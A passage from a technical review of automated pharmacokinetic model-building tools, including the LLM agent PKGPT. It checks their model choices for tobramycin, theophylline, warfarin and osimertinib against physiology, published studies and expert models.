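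Two tools can also disagree on real data. In *Evaluation of automatic model development tools pyDarwin and pharmpy*, Stübler, Vasyutin and Maas gave both programs the same permitted features and eleven clinical datasets from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. The tools chose the same absorption, distribution and elimination for only one dataset. Pharmpy's model had the lower BIC for ten datasets, so pyDarwin often passed over or never found a model that was better by that measure. The comparison can't separate the effect of how each tool scores models from the effect of how it searches for them.

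### Searches that return several models

Li and colleagues call penalties in a combined score "potentially arbitrary", and their 2026 study tried a search without them. It minimises the OFV and the number of parameters at the same time, without deciding how many points a parameter is worth. A model drops out only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. In the example above, Models A and B would both survive, since A is simpler and B fits better. A Model C with nine parameters and an OFV of 2,010 would drop out because A has fewer parameters and a lower OFV. The surviving models form the Pareto front.

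The team tested the method on DMAG and three antipsychotic drugs. For DMAG, the front ran from a model with 5 parameters and an OFV of 9,813 to one with 23 parameters and an OFV of 8,025. For three of the four drugs, the front also contained the model pyDarwin had chosen using penalties. A front can show which findings hold at different levels of complexity. For clozapine, every model on the front included an effect of sex on clearance, so a reviewer can take that effect seriously without first choosing a penalty.

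The modeller makes the final choice. The team applied the technical tests after the search instead of using them to steer it directly, and some models with a low OFV failed. Li and colleagues say that passing these tests isn't enough for a final decision, and they recommend also considering diagnostic plots, biological plausibility and clinical relevance. A company could automate the final choice by always taking the model with the lowest BIC, but it would again be relying on a single score. The shortlist may also contain no plausible model, because fit and parameter count are statistical measures that don't test plausibility.

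### What PKGPT's score measures

PKGPT rates every model from 0 to 100 on five weighted components:

| Component | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 30% | Whether the fit converged and the covariance step succeeded |
| Shrinkage | 25% | How far individual estimates collapse towards the average, given the size of the dataset |
| Stability | 20% | Signs of overfitting, such as a suspiciously low OFV |
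| Precision | 15% | Standard errors |
| Utility | 10% | Whether the model's complexity suits the size of the dataset |

The agent can stop once a model scores 65, provided the fit converged and shows no critical sign of overfitting. A model with full marks for convergence, shrinkage and stability would score 75, even if it scored zero for precision and utility.

All five components are statistical, and changing their weights can't fix that. Two models with the same five component scores get the same total under any weights, even if one has an impossible volume. Nothing in the score depends on which drug the patients took, so a tobramycin model with a tenfold error in its peripheral volume could come out as PKGPT's best. During development, Kwack and colleagues gave more weight to stability or shrinkage, which caught some failures but made the results worse on other datasets. They now propose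 adding a separate plausibility component.

Kwack and colleagues recommend making a successful covariance step a firm requirement, which would have stopped the tobramycin model because it failed that step. But PKGPT's best warfarin model converged, passed the covariance step and had only 6.9% shrinkage on clearance, even though it left out body weight, which the expert had included.

The agent enters its simplification phase only when shrinkage exceeds 95%, although individual estimates become unreliable at around 20 to 30%. Shrinkage on the theophylline volume was 85.2%, so it didn't trigger the phase. The team chose 95% to catch random effects whose variance had practically collapsed to zero, and worried that a lower trigger would make the agent simplify too early. That worry seems reasonable, because shrinkage on the absorption constant was 32.2% in the expert's own warfarin model, and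 a 30% trigger would have sent that model for simplification too.

When shrinkage for a parameter reaches 30%, a modeller should stop trusting plots of its individual estimates, though the model may still be fine. When it nears 100%, the modeller should probably remove the random effect. Kwack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out the best cutoff between these two levels, and a single number may not suit every parameter.

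The rule about low OFVs is harder to defend. PKGPT also enters the simplification phase when the OFV is below −50, which the team calls physiologically implausible. But an OFV has no physiological meaning, and its absolute value depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a study has 100 concentrations in ng/mL and the model's OFV is 1,000. If someone converts the data to mg/L, every concentration becomes a thousand times smaller, and the OFV of the equivalent model changes by

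−2 × 100 × ln(1,000) ≈ −1,382

The new OFV is −382, so the model now breaks the rule, even though the patients, the fitted curve and the ranking of competing models have not changed.

Elsewhere, Kwack and colleagues write the rule as a drop in OFV of more than 50 points in a small dataset. That version makes more sense because a sudden large drop can be a sign of overfitting, but it can also mean that the modeller has found a real effect. The expert's warfarin model had an OFV 190 points below PKGPT's, which the team attributes mainly to body weight and a delay before absorption. If the agent had made those improvements in one step, this version of the rule could have penalised it.

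### Which failures need an expert

Software can safely reject a candidate on its own when the failure is clear and it can easily try something else. It should record what it rejects, and a person needs to step in if every candidate fails. The division below is a suggestion based on the cases above, and no regulator prescribes it.

| Check | Software can act alone | A person should interpret |
|---|---|---|
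| Convergence | Fits from many starting values all fail | Several fits converge with similar OFVs but different estimates |
| Covariance step, correlation, condition number | A simpler model fits about as well and passes | The model fails, but the simpler one fits clearly worse |
| Standard errors | An optional feature has a huge standard error and hardly improves the fit | The imprecise estimate affects the dose |
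| Shrinkage | It is close to 100% and the variance is close to zero | It lies between about 30% and 95% |
| Residuals and visual predictive check | The model misses most of the data and a rival doesn't | The misfit is limited to the peak, the late samples or one group of patients |

The cases in the last column depend on the model's purpose and knowledge of the drug. For example, pyDarwin's best DMAG model makes volume proportional to body weight raised to the power 1.31, with a relative standard error of 26%. The approximate 95% confidence interval, 0.64 to 1.98, includes 1, which would make volume proportional to weight, but also values that would give very different predictions for the heaviest patients. Software can calculate the interval, but someone who knows the drug has to decide whether to keep 1.31, fix the power at 1 or collect more data.

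## Checking parameter estimates against physiology

To judge whether PKGPT's peripheral volume of 149 L is possible, a reviewer has to know that the drug was tobramycin, that it spreads mainly through the fluid outside the cells, and that the typical patient weighed 62 kg. The rest is mostly arithmetic, which software does well. Choosing what to compare each number with is harder, and the specialists who judged PKGPT's tobramycin model seem to have got one comparison wrong.

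### The steps of a plausibility check

The reviewer first converts every estimate to the same units, for a person of a stated size, because published numbers can contain unit errors. *Tobramycin Clearance Is Best Described by Renal Function Estimates* gives clearance as 6.42 L/h in its base model and 6.33 L/min in its final one. A resting heart pumps only about 5 L of blood a minute, so "L/min" must be a misprint for L/h. Lixoft's *Tobramycin case study*, a tutorial from the company behind Monolix, gives an elimination rate constant of 0.12 per minute, which would mean a half-life of under six minutes, though the rest of the tutorial uses hours. An agent that copied either figure as a starting value or a reference range would be wrong by a factor of 60.

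The reviewer then compares each estimate with the size of the body and the blood flow through its organs. These are rounded textbook figures for a healthy adult of 70 kg:

| Quantity | Rough value | Use in checking a model |
|---|---|---|
| Blood plasma | 3 L | A volume of distribution can hardly be smaller |
| Fluid outside the cells, including plasma | 14 L | Expected volume for a drug that stays out of cells |
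| All body water | 42 L | A larger volume suggests that the drug binds to tissue |
| Kidney filtration | 7 L/h | Expected clearance if the kidneys only filter the drug and it doesn't bind to protein |
| Liver blood flow | 90 L/h | Upper limit on clearance by the liver |

Clearance has an upper limit because an organ can't clean more blood than reaches it. Volume has only a lower limit, since tissue can absorb almost any amount of some drugs, so a reviewer also has to check the estimates against the drug's known behaviour. According to Pfizer's product information page *Clinical pharmacology*, the kidneys filter tobramycin out of the blood about as fast as they clear creatinine, a waste product used to measure kidney function. The median creatinine clearance in PKGPT's tobramycin data was 58 mL/min, or 3.5 L/h. PKGPT's clearance of 2.89 L/h and the human expert's 2.95 L/h are both about a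 sixth below that, which is close enough to pass.

Parameter estimates can each look acceptable alone but be absurd in combination. Some errors therefore only show up when the reviewer uses several estimates to calculate a derived quantity, such as the half-life, the total volume, or the share of a dose that leaves the body within a day.

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the data could have determined the value. To check, the reviewer can fix the suspicious parameter at a series of values, refit everything else each time, and compare the OFVs. In *Osimertinib Cost Minimization in Non‐Small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC) Treatment*, Westra, Kruithof and colleagues (2025) did this with 88 concentrations of a lung cancer drug from 11 patients, fixing the absorption constant at nine values between 0.05 and 0.45 per hour. As the constant fell towards zero, the OFV kept improving and the estimated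 volume also shrank towards zero, but the diagnostic plots got no better. The team concluded that the data couldn't determine the constant and fixed it at 0.24, a value from an earlier model.

Their final volume was 990 L, almost the same as the 986 L in that earlier model. This match may not be independent confirmation, because the volume had changed whenever the absorption constant changed, and the borrowed constant may have produced part of the agreement. A reviewer who finds that an estimate matches the literature should check whether the modeller took any other parameter from the same paper.

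### Theophylline: the right clearance with the wrong volume

PKGPT's best theophylline run gave a clearance of 0.0399 L/h per kilogram of body weight, and the expert's model gave 0.0404. The volumes were 1.29 and 0.465 L/kg. With the half-life formula for one compartment, this becomes

PKGPT: 0.693 × 1.29 / 0.0399 = 22 hours

Expert: 0.693 × 0.465 / 0.0404 = 8 hours

Both models predict nearly the same average concentration from a repeated dose, because that average depends on clearance, but they differ in how soon concentrations level off. This takes four to five half-lives, which is about a day and a half in the expert's model and about four days in PKGPT's.

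The disagreement is more dangerous for a loading dose, a large first dose meant to reach the target concentration straight away. The simplest calculation multiplies the target concentration by the volume. For a 70 kg patient and a target of 10 mg/L, the expert's volume gives 326 mg and PKGPT's gives 903 mg. If the expert is right, the larger dose would bring the patient to nearly 28 mg/L, and theophylline can cause seizures at high concentrations.

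The expert is probably right. The expert's volume estimate had a relative standard error of only 4.3%, so these data seem able to determine volume well. The expert's OFV was also 33 points lower. Kwack and colleagues took the 85.2% shrinkage on PKGPT's volume as a sign of too many parameters, but the numbers suggest a more specific explanation.

Suppose all twelve patients really had volumes near 0.465 L/kg. To get there from a typical value of 1.29, the software would have to give each patient a random effect η of about ln(0.465 / 1.29) = −1.02. The individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The variance of η is roughly the average of its square, so it should come out near

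1.02² + 0.15² = 1.06

PKGPT's estimate of that variance was 1.06. It could be a coincidence, but it looks as though the typical volume got stuck at a bad value and the software compensated by shifting every patient down by the same amount. The curves for the twelve patients would then fit reasonably well, but a simulation of new patients, whose volumes scatter around 1.29, would be badly off. A reviewer could confirm or reject this explanation in a minute by looking at the average η that NONMEM prints for each parameter, which should be close to zero.

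Another PKGPT run estimated theophylline's clearance at 2.38 L/h/kg. For a 70 kg adult that is 167 L/h, nearly twice the blood flow through the liver, which removes most of the drug. After a tablet, though, a model can only estimate CL/F, the clearance divided by the bioavailability. A sound model of a drug with a true clearance of 50 L/h and an F of 0.3 would also give 167 L/h. Almost all of a theophylline dose reaches the blood, so low bioavailability can't explain this estimate, and it is impossible. A program that applied the liver limit to every oral drug would reject some good models along with this one.

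### Tobramycin: two models of the same patients

Lixoft traces the tobramycin data to a study from the 1980s. Aarons, Vozeh and colleagues (1989), in *Population pharmacokinetics of tobramycin*, had analysed blood levels that hospital staff measured during the routine care of 97 patients. PKGPT and the human expert both chose two compartments for these data, but arrived at very different bodies:

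| | PKGPT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, CL | 2.89 L/h | 2.95 L/h |
| Central volume, V1 | 19.4 L | 4.59 L |
| Intercompartmental clearance, Q | 1.73 L/h | 6.85 L/h |
| Peripheral volume, V2 | 149 L | 13.2 L |
| Total volume, V1 + V2 | 168 L | 17.8 L |
| Early half-life | 2.9 hours | 16 minutes |
| Terminal half-life | 97 hours | 5.2 hours |
| OFV | 161.73 | 173.11 |

The half-lives and total volumes are derived. The terminal half-life describes the slower of the two phases in which the concentration falls. To calculate it, the reviewer turns the estimates into rate constants:

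k10 = CL / V1, k12 = Q / V1, k21 = Q / V2

With s as the sum of all three, the rate of the slow phase is

β = ½ × (s − √(s² − 4 × k10 × k21))

PKGPT's rate constants are 0.149, 0.0892 and 0.0116 per hour, which give a β of 0.00713 per hour and a terminal half-life of 0.693 / 0.00713 = 97 hours. The expert's rate constants are 0.643, 1.49 and 0.519 per hour, which give a β of 0.132 per hour and a terminal half-life of 5.2 hours.

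Kwack and colleagues judged PKGPT's peripheral volume implausible because tobramycin stays mainly in the fluid outside cells, which led them to expect 10 to 15 L. Yet both models fit the same blood samples. Their predictions for a typical patient after a single rapid injection of 80 mg show how that can happen:

| Time after injection | PKGPT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.1 mg/L | 17.4 mg/L |
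| 1 hour | 3.3 mg/L | 3.6 mg/L |
| 4 hours | 1.6 mg/L | 1.7 mg/L |
| 8 hours | 0.65 mg/L | 0.98 mg/L |
| 24 hours | 0.08 mg/L | 0.12 mg/L |
| 48 hours | 0.06 mg/L | 0.005 mg/L |

The two curves are nearly the same between one and four hours. They differ by a factor of four in the first minutes, when nurses rarely draw blood, and by a factor of eleven after two days, when both are below the lowest concentration in the dataset (about 0.1 mg/L, according to Lixoft).

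### Why the data can't settle the peripheral volume

Drug moves from the central compartment into the tissues at a rate that depends on Q, and it returns at a rate that depends on Q / V2. When V2 is very large, so little drug returns within a day that the tissues act almost like a second route of elimination. Blood samples from one dosing interval then give information about how fast drug enters the tissues but hardly any about V2.

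Doubling V2 in PKGPT's model, from 149 to about 300 L, shows how weak the information about V2 is. The terminal half-life doubles to 194 hours, but the concentration eight hours after a single dose drops only from 0.65 to 0.63 mg/L. Repeated doses widen the gap because drug builds up in the tissues. After three days of 80 mg every eight hours, the two versions predict 1.21 and 1.00 mg/L just before the next dose. This 18% difference is still smaller than the 21% scatter of single measurements around the predictions that Aarons and colleagues found in these patients. Data from many patients could still reveal the difference, but the fitting software can offset part of it by adjusting each patient's clearance.

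The data do contain signs of a slow phase. When Lixoft moved from one compartment to two, the BIC improved by 27 points and the model stopped underpredicting low concentrations. Because the data were sparse, Lixoft gave every patient the same k12 and k21. The published values, 0.0303 and 0.1 per hour, make the peripheral volume 0.3 times the central volume. Lixoft's example patient, who weighs 78 kg and has poor kidney function, would have a central volume of 24 L and a peripheral volume of about 7 L.

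Three teams have estimated peripheral volumes of about 7, 13 and 149 L from what appears to be the same dataset. Lixoft also refitted its model from five random starting points and got the same answer each time. This is reassuring about the software, but it only shows that the answer is stable for one set of equations. Changing the covariates, the random effects or the error model can still greatly change a weakly determined parameter.

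PKGPT's OFV is 11.38 points lower than the expert's, but this difference has no p-value because the models aren't nested. Two models are nested when fixing parameters of the larger one turns it into the smaller one. For nested models that differ by one parameter, a difference of 10.83 points corresponds to a p-value of 0.001. PKGPT's model lets V1 vary randomly between patients and has no covariates, while the expert's model uses kidney function and body weight as covariates and has no random variation in V1, so fixing parameters in either model can't produce the other.

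The BIC can compare models that aren't nested, and it would also favor PKGPT's model, because that model appears to have one parameter fewer. But the BIC compares whole models, and PKGPT's advantage could come largely from letting V1 vary, so it provides hardly any support for a V2 of 149 L in particular. Measuring that support would require fixing V2 at 15 L in PKGPT's model, refitting the other parameters, and seeing how far the OFV rises.

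### Was the verdict on tobramycin right?

A terminal half-life of 97 hours is realistic for tobramycin, even though hospitals commonly give the drug every eight hours. *Accumulation pharmacokinetics of tobramycin* (1978) describes 35 patients whose blood levels fell in two phases after treatment stopped, the second with an average half-life of 146 hours. In five of them, the researchers recovered all the remaining drug by collecting urine for 10 to 20 days. In four who died, the tissues contained the amount that a two-compartment model had predicted.

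*Single-dose accumulation pharmacokinetics of tobramycin and netilmicin in normal volunteers* reports a terminal half-life of 96 hours for tobramycin in 11 healthy people, after a single dose and 30 days of urine collection. PKGPT's figure is 97 hours. Both studies come from the State University of New York at Buffalo, so they aren't fully independent. Still, drug recovered from urine and tissue is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the equations. Schentag, Plaut and Cerra (1981), in *Comparative nephrotoxicity of gentamicin and tobramycin*, confirmed the predicted build-up in the same ways across 89 courses of treatment with the two drugs.

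A reviewer who looks up tobramycin's half-life is more likely to find a figure much smaller than 97 hours. *Pharmacokinetics of the Aminoglycoside Antibiotic Tobramycin in Humans* (Naber, Westenfelder and Madsen, 1973) describes a dosing interval of 6 to 8 hours as two to three half-lives, which implies a half-life of about three hours. That figure is for the fast phase, which has a half-life of 2.9 hours in PKGPT's model. A reviewer who rejected the model because 97 hours is much longer than three would be comparing its slow phase with the published fast phase.

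PKGPT's model sends too much drug into the tissues, which is a stronger objection to it than its long half-life. In that model, the kidneys have removed only 66% of a single dose after 24 hours. Pfizer gives a recovery of up to 93% in urine within that time for people with normal kidneys. The patients in the dataset had weaker kidneys, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but doubling the model's clearance to allow for this raises the share only to about 80%. In the expert's model, the kidneys remove 97% in a day, even at the patients' reduced clearance. A small part of each tobramycin dose apparently does stay in the tissues for days. PKGPT's model gets that duration about right but makes the stored amount too large, so the objection to 149 L stands.

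The objection to V1 is much weaker. Kwack and colleagues called PKGPT's central volume of 19.4 L too high because they expected about 0.25 L/kg, or 15 L for a 62 kg adult. RxKinetics, a maker of dosing software, gives almost the same figure, 0.26 L/kg, as the average volume for this family of antibiotics in a one-compartment model. The single volume in such a model represents all the space the drug reaches. The figure should therefore probably be compared with the total volume, which is close to it in the expert's model (17.8 L) and far above it in PKGPT's (168 L).

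If 15 L were the correct reference value for V1, the expert's estimate of 4.59 L would be further off than PKGPT's 19.4 L. Yet Kwack and colleagues describe all the expert's volumes as plausible. For these patients, Aarons and colleagues estimated an initial volume of 0.327 L/kg, or 20 L at 62 kg, which is very close to PKGPT's estimate. Another research group, which took many samples per person, obtained a value between the two models' estimates. *Tobramycin Clearance Is Best Described by Renal Function Estimates* reports a central volume of 10.6 L and a peripheral volume of 4.35 L for a 70 kg adult.

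The choice of V1 matters for dosing. Lixoft uses a target peak of 6 to 7 mg/L and a usual dose of 1 to 2 mg/kg, which is 62 to 124 mg for a 62 kg patient. A program that wrongly took the peak to be the concentration immediately after a rapid injection would calculate the dose by multiplying 6.5 mg/L by V1. It would recommend 126 mg with PKGPT's model, just above the usual range, and 30 mg with the expert's model, half the usual minimum. The error would come mainly from the program's definition of the peak, because clinicians measure the peak later, when the two models predict nearly the same concentration. But anyone who used the expert's model as the reference for all purposes would get the 30 mg recommendation from such a program.

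Neither model's terminal half-life matches the original analysis. Aarons and colleagues estimated 26.6 ± 9.4 hours and noted that this was much shorter than earlier reports. Even doubling the margin gives a range of about 8 to 45 hours, which excludes both models' values of 5.2 and 97 hours. Their model also predicted concentrations well in 34 further patients, while neither PKGPT's model nor the expert's has been tested this way. The expert's peripheral volume is more plausible than PKGPT's, but the slow phase in the expert's model is probably too fast.

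More computing on these 97 patients is unlikely to settle the matter. Blood samples from the first minutes after a dose would determine V1, and samples from the days after treatment ends would determine the slow phase. Without those samples, the sensible choice of model depends on its use. For ordinary dosing, one compartment may be enough, and RxKinetics reports that it predicts blood levels accurately. *Personalized tobramycin dosing in children with cystic fibrosis* dropped its second compartment because the OFV varied by 201 points. But a one-compartment model can't predict how much drug collects in the tissues over a long treatment, so it would be unsuitable for studying that buildup.

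### Hard bounds

Kwack and colleagues propose several automatic remedies. The most direct is to give NONMEM a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, so that the search never tries impossible values. Modellers already set simple limits, such as forbidding negative clearances, and these do no harm because no sound model would reach them.

A tight limit is riskier. If someone reran PKGPT's tobramycin model with V2 capped at 30 L, the search would probably stop at the cap, because the same data gave an estimate of 149 L before. If the other estimates stayed the same, the terminal half-life would be 21 hours. A reviewer might see that this is close to the 26.6 hours from the original analysis and conclude that the model had improved. But the agreement would come entirely from the choice of cap, since a cap of 20 or 60 L would have produced a different half-life from the same data.

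In the osimertinib example, too, if Westra and colleagues had let NONMEM estimate the absorption constant with a lower limit of 0.05 per hour, the estimate would probably have ended up at 0.05. That value doesn't look strange. Because they tried a series of fixed values instead, they could see that the OFV kept improving as the constant got smaller.

NONMEM's output often shows when a parameter estimate has stopped at a bound. In PKGPT's best theophylline and tobramycin models, the failed covariance step came with a boundary warning. Requiring a successful covariance step, as Kwack and colleagues recommend, would catch many of these estimates. Software can also test for this by moving the bound and refitting the model. If the estimate moves with the bound, the data aren't determining it, and the report to the reviewer should list the bound as an assumption.

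### General limits and drug-class ranges

A less restrictive option is to let the search run freely and flag suspicious results afterwards. Kwack and colleagues, for example, suggest flagging any apparent volume above 500 L for an oral small-molecule drug. The apparent volume is the volume of distribution divided by the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood (V / F), so it rises when a drug binds to tissue and also when that fraction is small.

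The apparent volume of osimertinib, the lung cancer drug in Westra's study, exceeds the 500 L limit in all four published models collected in *Osimertinib Optimal Dosing Through Population Pharmacokinetics in Virtual Patients with NSCLC* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The models are based on groups of 53 to 778 patients and give apparent volumes from 974 to 1,271 L. Two people worked on both that paper and PKGPT, which suggests that the 500 L limit was a quick illustration and that nobody had tested it against many drugs.

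The volumes are large, but they agree with what else is known about osimertinib. In the model with the most patients, the apparent volume is 986 L and the apparent clearance is 14.2 L/h. These give a half-life of 0.693 × 986 / 14.2 = 48 hours, close to the average of 48.3 hours that Lim and colleagues cite. If a program had capped the volume at 500 L and left the clearance alone, the half-life would have been 24 hours, and the model would have predicted much larger swings in drug concentration between daily tablets than patients have.

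The same limit would have missed the theophylline error, because PKGPT's volume of 1.29 L/kg amounts to 90 L in a 70 kg adult, far below 500 L. A limit high enough for all oral drugs can't catch a threefold error in one of them, and 500 L is too low for some oral drugs.

Ranges for a family of related drugs should work better. For aminoglycosides, the family that includes tobramycin, Kwack and colleagues suggest flagging a peripheral volume above 30 L. That limit would have flagged the 149 L estimate and passed the expert's 13.2 L. But drugs in one family can differ a good deal. In the Buffalo volunteer study, the same eleven people received tobramycin and netilmicin, another aminoglycoside. Netilmicin had about half of tobramycin's clearance, and its terminal half-life was 161 hours, compared with tobramycin's 96.

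The range also depends on how long researchers kept sampling. Wenk, Spring and colleagues, in *Multicompartment pharmacokinetics of netilmicin*, followed the drug in urine for 72 hours and used three compartments. They found a total volume of 0.68 L/kg, three to four times what earlier studies had reported. For a 62 kg patient, that is 42 L. If about 15 L were central, the remaining 27 L would be just under the proposed limit, and in a heavier patient the remainder would exceed that limit. A reviewer using a range built from short studies would have flagged this result as an error, even though it was probably real and revealed by the longer sampling.

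A usable range should therefore state the number of compartments, the patients' size and kidney function, and how long the studies collected samples, as well as the drug name. Software can store these details and apply them to every candidate model, but someone who knows the drug has to decide which studies resemble the one under review. A wrong flag only takes some of a reviewer's time, because it sends the model to a person to check, while a wrong hard limit changes the estimate itself.

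### Informative priors

The third remedy is a prior, a statement of what earlier studies suggest about a parameter and how sure the modeller is of it. The software adds a penalty to the OFV that grows as the estimate moves away from the expected value. In one common form, with an expected value m and a width s on the logarithmic scale, the penalty for V2 is

((ln V2 − ln m) / s)²

Suppose a modeller expects 13 L and chooses s = 0.5, so that values between about 8 and 21 L count as unsurprising. An estimate of 149 L carries a penalty of 24 points. If 149 L fitted the data better than 13 L by 11 points, roughly the gap between PKGPT's OFV and the expert's, the prior would outweigh the data and pull the estimate most of the way back towards 13 L. With s = 1, the penalty is 6 points, and the estimate would stay much closer to 149 L. So when the data are weak, the choice of s can determine the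 estimate, and the modeller has to be able to justify it.

Unlike a hard bound, a prior has no limit at which the estimate can get stuck, and strong data can override it. It can still hide weak data, though, because the final estimate may have a standard error that looks acceptable but partly reflects earlier studies. The remedy is to fit the model with and without the prior and report both results. If the estimate and its uncertainty hardly differ from those in the prior, the new study has added almost no information about that parameter.

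The source of the prior matters too. PKGPT's tobramycin data appear to come from the same patients as the 1989 analysis, so using that analysis as a prior would count the same blood samples twice and make the estimates look more certain than they are. The nlmixr2 model library has a larger alternative, a two-compartment model built from 5,605 concentrations in 732 patients at eight centres. But 524 of those patients were children, and many had cystic fibrosis, which raises the volume of distribution of these antibiotics to about 0.35 L/kg, according to RxKinetics. An agent could find this model in seconds and copy its estimates into the code, but before anyone relies on the result, a pharmacologist should decide how far those estimates apply to adults with failing kidneys and widen the prior accordingly.

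## Checking the structure and the patient factors in the model

A model can also be inadequate even when all its estimates look normal. PKGPT's best warfarin model had a clearance of 0.133 L/h and a volume of 7.22 L, which give a half-life of 38 hours. The human expert's values for a 70 kg patient were 0.135 L/h and 7.86 L, which give 40 hours. Both models would pass any sensible range check for warfarin, yet the expert's had a far lower OFV (294.41 compared with 484.43). PKGPT's model left out body weight and the delay before drug from a tablet starts to enter the blood.

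### How normal estimates hide an omission

In the expert's model, absorption begins 0.825 hours after the patient swallows the tablet and then runs quickly, with a constant of 1.15 per hour. In PKGPT's model, it begins at once but runs at less than half that rate, 0.545 per hour. The average time the drug takes to reach the blood is the delay plus one divided by the absorption constant:

Expert: 0.825 + 1 / 1.15 = 1.7 hours

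PKGPT: 1 / 0.545 = 1.8 hours

Slow absorption therefore makes up for the missing delay, as Kwack and colleagues also concluded. For a 70 kg patient who takes 105 mg, the two models predict similar concentrations after a day, 9.7 and 9.1 mg/L. But after half an hour, PKGPT's model predicts 3.5 mg/L, while the expert's predicts no drug in the blood. The error shows only in the earliest samples, so a reviewer should check the fit to those samples separately. Kwack and colleagues suggest that automated tools should always test a delay for drugs taken by mouth.

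PKGPT's model omits the effect of weight on volume, and an average over all patients can hide this because the errors for light and heavy patients partly cancel. *A novel method based on unbiased correlations tests for covariate selection* (Ayral, Si Abdallah and colleagues, 2021) describes what appears to be the same warfarin dataset, in which 32 people each took a single dose of 1.5 mg per kilogram. The expert's model makes volume proportional to weight, so dose divided by volume is 13.4 mg/L for everyone. PKGPT's model gives every patient a volume of 7.22 L, with no random variation, so the same calculation gives 10.4 mg/L for a 50 kg patient and 20.8 mg/L for a 100 kg patient. A plot of the residuals against weight should show a slope.

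For long-term treatment, the effect of weight on clearance matters more. The expert's model makes clearance proportional to weight to the power 0.75, which gives 0.105 L/h at 50 kg and 0.176 L/h at 100 kg. On the same daily dose, the 50 kg patient's average concentration would be 1.7 times that of the 100 kg patient, but PKGPT's model predicts no difference. Doctors adjust warfarin doses using clotting tests, so this error would mainly affect the starting dose.

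### Was the effect of weight too weak to detect?

Kwack and colleagues don't report how much of the 190-point gap in OFV came from weight and how much from the delay. Four fits would show this: one with neither feature, one with only weight, one with only the delay and one with both, keeping everything else the same.

They suggest that PKGPT missed weight because stepwise selection isn't sensitive enough to find moderate effects in 32 patients. This is hard to accept for volume, because in the stepwise search by Ayral and colleagues, adding weight to volume improved the fit by 26.2 points, nearly seven times the 3.84 needed. Adding weight to clearance then improved it by 5.1 points, and adding age to clearance by another 4.3.

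However, their starting model already included the delay and let all four parameters vary randomly between patients. PKGPT's final model had no delay and no random variation in volume. The poor fit to early samples may have increased the residual error enough to hide the effect of weight, or the agent may never have tested weight on volume. Kwack and colleagues have published the files from every run, so someone could check which happened. Either way, PKGPT's earlier choices about structure seem a more likely reason for missing the effect of weight than the number of patients.

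The explanation is more plausible for clearance. Ayral and colleagues used 3.84 as the threshold for both adding and removing covariates, while PKGPT uses 6.63 for removal. Under PKGPT's rule, their search would have removed age from clearance, worsening the fit by 4.3 points, and then weight, worsening it by another 5.1. Only the effect of weight on volume would have remained. So even a well-run stepwise search of these data could leave weight out of clearance, which determines the long-term dose.

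### Errors in stepwise selection

The false-positive risks of 5% at the 3.84 threshold and 1% at the 6.63 threshold apply to a single test, but a search involves many. The warfarin search had three covariates and four parameters, which gives twelve possible relationships. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46% at the lower threshold and 11% at the higher one.

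The effects that pass the threshold also tend to look larger than they are, because an overestimated effect passes more easily. According to Ayral and colleagues, some researchers found this bias severe in small datasets, while others found it minor in realistic searches.

When covariates are correlated, a search can also select the wrong one. At the start of the warfarin search, sex and weight were both strongly associated with volume (p-values of about 0.0001 and 0.0000004). Once weight was in the model, the p-value for sex rose to 0.5. If the study hadn't recorded weight, the search would probably have accepted sex instead, and the model would have predicted the same volume for a 50 kg man and a 100 kg man.

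The order of the steps can also decide the result, because covariates, like other features, may matter only in combination, as *Application of a single-objective, hybrid genetic algorithm approach to pharmacokinetic model building* notes. Ayral and colleagues saw this when they compared the standard stepwise search with their own method on a dataset of 176 people. At the fifth step, the standard search added an effect of the number of diseases on another part of the model, because it gave the largest improvement available, and then found nothing more worth adding. Their method instead added an effect of weight on kidney clearance. After that, an effect of end-stage kidney disease on clearance also qualified, which the standard search had missed because of its choice at the fifth step. The final model from their method fitted 40 points better.

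Ayral and colleagues all worked for Lixoft, which sells the software containing their method. In another dataset, the standard search found a model 8.4 points better than the one their method found. A bad sequence of steps can lead either method to a worse model.

### Including patient factors on prior knowledge

A modeller can decide in advance which patient factors to include in the model instead of searching for them. In an analysis described by Metrum Research Group (2004), the modellers chose factors for their scientific interest and plausible mechanism, with help from exploratory plots, and avoided closely correlated pairs. They then estimated all the effects together and calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrap, refitting the model to many datasets made by resampling the original one. They judged clinical importance from the size of each effect and its interval, without significance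 tests.

The difference matters most for small studies. Suppose clearance is proportional to kidney function raised to a power, and the estimated power is 0.5 with an interval from −0.1 to 1.1. A stepwise search would drop the effect as not significant, and the final model would predict the same clearance for everyone. But under that interval, a patient with six times another patient's kidney function could have anything from slightly lower clearance to seven times as much. Keeping the effect in the model shows the reader how uncertain it is.

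The expert's warfarin model relies even more on prior knowledge, because it fixes the powers for weight at 0.75 and 1 instead of estimating them. This adds no parameters, but the model can't show whether these patients differ from the usual pattern. A modeller can test that by estimating the powers once and checking whether the fixed values lie within the intervals around the estimates.

Software could take over some of this work. Kwack and colleagues propose giving PKGPT a checklist for each drug class, such as kidney function for drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, and lower thresholds for well-established effects. Chasseloup, Yngman and Karlsson (2020) studied a similar mixture of prior knowledge and data, called prior-adjusted covariate selection, in *Comparison of covariate selection methods with correlated covariates*. A checklist should catch that body weight is missing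 from the warfarin model, but it only ensures that a factor is included. The size of the effect can still be wrong, as it is in the expert's tobramycin model.

### Kidney function and the tobramycin dose

PKGPT tested creatinine clearance and weight on the tobramycin data, and neither passed the 3.84 threshold. The expert included both. In the expert's model, clearance depends on creatinine clearance (CLCR) as follows:

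CL = 2.95 × (CLCR / 58)^0.236

For patients with creatinine clearances of 20 and 120 mL/min, the expert's model gives drug clearances of 2.3 and 3.5 L/h, while PKGPT's model gives 2.89 L/h for both. The expert's model is clearly better in this respect, but a sixfold difference in kidney function changes its drug clearance by a factor of only 1.5, which is surprisingly little for a drug that leaves the body almost entirely through the kidneys.

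Two other analyses of apparently the same patients found a much stronger effect. Aarons and colleagues estimated clearance in L/h as 0.059 times creatinine clearance in mL/min. Lixoft reports clearances of 2.6 L/h at 40 mL/min and 5.7 L/h at 100 mL/min, which imply a power of 0.86. The table extends Lixoft's curve to the same two patients and gives the daily dose needed under each model for an average concentration of 2.5 mg/L.

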